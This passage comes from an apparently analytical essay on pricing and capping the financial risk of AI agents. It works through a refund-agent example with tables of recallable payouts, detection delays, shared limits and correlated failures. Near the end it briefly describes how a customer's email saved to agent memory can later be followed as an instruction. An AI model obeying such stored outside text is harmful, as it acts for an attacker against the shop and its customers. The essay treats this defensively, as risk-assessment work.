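Here p is the probability of a loss, v is a discount for unclear causes, ρ is the share the customer bears, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the most the insurer will pay. E is the average over possible sizes of loss. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing a $20,000 loss, and the policy has a $2,000 deductible, a $15,000 limit, a customer's share of 20% and a v of 0.9. The claimable loss is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $15,000 = $1,080, but the expected harm is 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000. The $2,000 is the better measure of authority, because a deductible changes who pays without changing what the agent can do.

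### How well the estimates hold up

Xu and colleagues report that their method had an average pricing error of $569 an episode, compared with $17,700 for charging every customer the same price. The test used 25,000 synthetic episodes. For each episode, the simulator drew a hidden probability of failure, used it to set the correct price, and generated the agent's actions from it with some noise. A method that reads those actions was therefore bound to do well. The result shows that a single price works poorly when customers' exposure differs widely, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict a real agent's losses to within $569.

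Experts reviewed labels for 300 real traces of coding agents and accepted 295 unchanged. They fully agreed with the explanation of the loss in 53.7% of cases and partly agreed in the rest. The review sheet already had suggested answers, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the review doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

The evidence is weakest on prediction. The researchers tested how well the trace method could tell failed tasks from successful ones on 5,000 traces of coding agents. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5. The trace method scored 0.637, a neural network trained on sequences of tool calls scored 0.676, and the blended score R scored 0.548 on its own. A curve that preserves the order of the scores can't improve an AUC, so the 0.637 must depend on more than R.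 Task failure is only a stand-in for financial loss, since an agent can fail harmlessly or do damage while completing the task.

In the tests on 1,000 real traces, pricing risks correctly didn't reduce the worst losses unless risky actions were also reviewed or stopped. Choosing those actions by expected loss cut the worst losses by 72% and sent 18.8% of episodes to review. A fixed rule that stopped every deletion, database change and financial action intervened in 25.7% of episodes and left larger losses. The dollar amounts again come from the researchers' own rules, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the totals.

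### Whether reading can cause a loss

Xu and colleagues set α to zero for reads, so they hold that a read-only action can't generate a claimable loss, regardless of the other factors. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* similarly assigns zero efficacy in every environment to agents that only observe.

The underwriting paper's own data make this hard to accept. To check that their categories covered real losses, Xu and colleagues sorted 10,037 incidents from a public database of security breaches. They assigned 93.1% to exposure of private data or secrets, which usually requires someone to obtain the data first. Their examples of large losses include the Equifax breach, which led to a $575 million settlement. A database of security breaches naturally contains many exposures, so the 93.1% figure doesn't estimate how often an agent's reading causes harm, but the paper's evidence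 does show that access to data can be very expensive.

An α of zero for reading a record can be justified when the same agent reads the record and emails it in the same trace, because the loss comes from the disclosure and sending an email already has an α of 0.80. But the loss is missed if a web request, which also counts as a read, carries the data out, if a helper sends the record in another session, or if a thief copies what the agent has stored.

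The amount of data also matters, but an action's score hardly reflects it. Reading one customer's record and reading all of them both score zero. Blast radius has a weight of 0.25 for customer support and the curve runs from 0.5 to 1, so if the agent then emails what it has read, emailing the whole database can score at most 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1 more than emailing one record. The separate estimate of the size of the loss may reflect the difference.

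Chen also assigns no cost to a read but gives reads a separate budget, and leaves pricing privacy to later work. The separate budget is better because it lets the shop limit the number of records read without first pricing them.

### The refund agent on one page

The assessment below lists each kind of harm on its own line. Its two columns describe the agent as it is now and the same agent with a shared limit of $2,000 in any 24 hours.

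| Line | No total limit | Shared $2,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limit | $100 a refund | $100 a refund |
| People needed for a refund of up to $100 | None | None |
| Agents that can work at once | 4 | 4 |
| Most they can pay out in a night | $240,000 | $2,000 |
| Part of that beyond recall when the run ends | $192,000 | $2,000 |
| Most they can pay out in 30 nights | $7,200,000 | $60,000 |
| Emails | No limit, and nobody can recall them | No limit, and nobody can recall them |
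| Customer records exposed | Potentially all, with no way to retrieve copies | Potentially all, with no way to retrieve copies |
| Who can cancel a refund | Staff, within two hours | Staff, within two hours |

The $240,000 total comes from four agents each paying 60 refunds an hour, at $100 per refund, for ten hours. It assumes that each agent has its own hourly limit and that the helpers start at the beginning of the night. The $192,000 figure also assumes that the manager discovers the problem when the run ends and immediately cancels every refund from the last two hours.

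The version with the limit is lower on three lines and no higher on any other, so the original version dominates it. Anyone who trusts the figures can accept that the limit is an improvement, however they weigh money against privacy. The two versions can be ranked because the report gives the amount of money that can't be recalled, rather than the share, which rises under the limit.

The emails and records lines are the same in both columns. A manager who has just cut the possible payout by more than 99% might think the agent is now safe, but it is still unsafe in those two areas.

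### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the amount beyond recall.

| Assumption | No total limit | Shared $2,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| As in the report | $192,000 | $2,000 |
| Discovery after 2 hours | $0 | $0 |
| Discovery after 4 hours | $48,000 | $2,000 |
| Discovery after 6 hours | $96,000 | $2,000 |
| Discovery after 12 hours | $240,000 | $2,000 |
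| The four agents share 60 refunds an hour | $48,000 | $2,000 |
| Staff can cancel for 4 hours | $144,000 | $2,000 |

Without a total limit, the loss depends most on detection time, which can change it from nothing to $240,000. Each hour of delay after the second adds $24,000 until nothing can be recalled. The shop should therefore measure how soon someone would notice before it refines any other figure.

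With the shared limit, the agents can spend the whole $2,000 in five minutes, so detection time makes almost no difference to the loss. The loss now depends on whether the limit is shared and enforced. It would be $8,000 if each agent had its own limit, and would return to $192,000 if the payment service didn't apply the limit at all. The shop can check this in a few minutes by having all four agents request refunds to a test account at the same time and counting how many go through.

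Detection time still matters for the emails in both versions. Emails have no undo window, so every message the agents send before someone notices is permanent.

### Adding probabilities

The one-page report gives the worst outcomes but not how likely they are, which an expected loss takes into account. The next table applies the two earlier error patterns to the four agents working at the full rate. In one pattern, errors are independent, and in the other, a shared fault spoils every refund on one night in a thousand. Both again average one error in a thousand refunds, and the manager discovers errors only when the run ends.

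| Loss beyond recall | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average night | $192 | $192 |
| Average of the worst 5% of nights | About $530 | $3,840 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% of nights | About $800 | $192,000 |

The two cases have the same expected loss, so distinguishing them requires a measure of the worst outcomes. Xu and colleagues use the average of the worst 5%, which insurers call the conditional value at risk. For the shared fault, that average is $3,840, one-fiftieth of what the shop would lose on the bad night, because 49 of every 50 nights in the average have no loss. If disasters are rarer than the chosen tail, the report should use a narrower tail or also state the maximum loss.

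Owning many agents doesn't average this risk away if the agents share a cause of failure. Xu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for insurers, who can't remove the risk by adding customers if one faulty model update affects every customer at once.

An expected loss is worth calculating when the shop has a basis for the probabilities, such as several months of checked refunds. Without that basis, the $192 would look precise but rest on a guess, and reporting the $192,000 would be more honest.

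### When to measure again

An assessment describes one configuration, so some changes should trigger a new one.

| Change | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| New tool | A tool that issues store credit could pay customers outside the refund limit |
| New credential | If the payment service counts by credential, giving each helper its own turns a $2,000 limit into $8,000 |
| New helper | Without a total limit, a fourth helper adds $60,000 a night |
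| New model | Error rates and past tests may no longer apply |
| New running schedule | Without a total limit, twelve hours instead of ten raises the nightly maximum to $288,000, with $240,000 beyond recall when the run ends |

A new model is the easiest of these to overlook because the settings stay the same. When Chen gave three models unrestricted access to the same database tasks, their average losses ranged from $988 to $1,226. A model change may alter the expected loss without changing the maximum payout. Shajari distinguishes valid evidence from evidence that applies. A test of last month's model is still valid, but it may not apply to the model now in use.

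Besides a new phase of the work, Zhang and Zhang list another change that an inventory of tools wouldn't reveal. Outside text can become a lasting instruction, as when an agent saves a customer's email to memory and later follows it.

The analyst can avoid repeating the whole assessment each time by recording which facts each line of the report depends on. Shajari does this with a graph that links components and operating conditions to the evidence and permissions that depend on them. In the shop's report, the amount that can't be recalled depends on the manager's hours and the payment service's cancellation rules as well as on the agent. If the manager starts work two hours later, that line must be recalculated even though the agent hasn't changed.

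A tighter limit may also not take effect immediately, because requests the software approved earlier may still be in a queue. Shajari's prototype numbers each version of an agent's authority and attaches that number to every approved order. If the authority changes before an order goes out, the numbers no longer match and the gateway rejects the order. If the payment service has no similar check, the shop should count the refunds already in the queue on top of the new $2,000.
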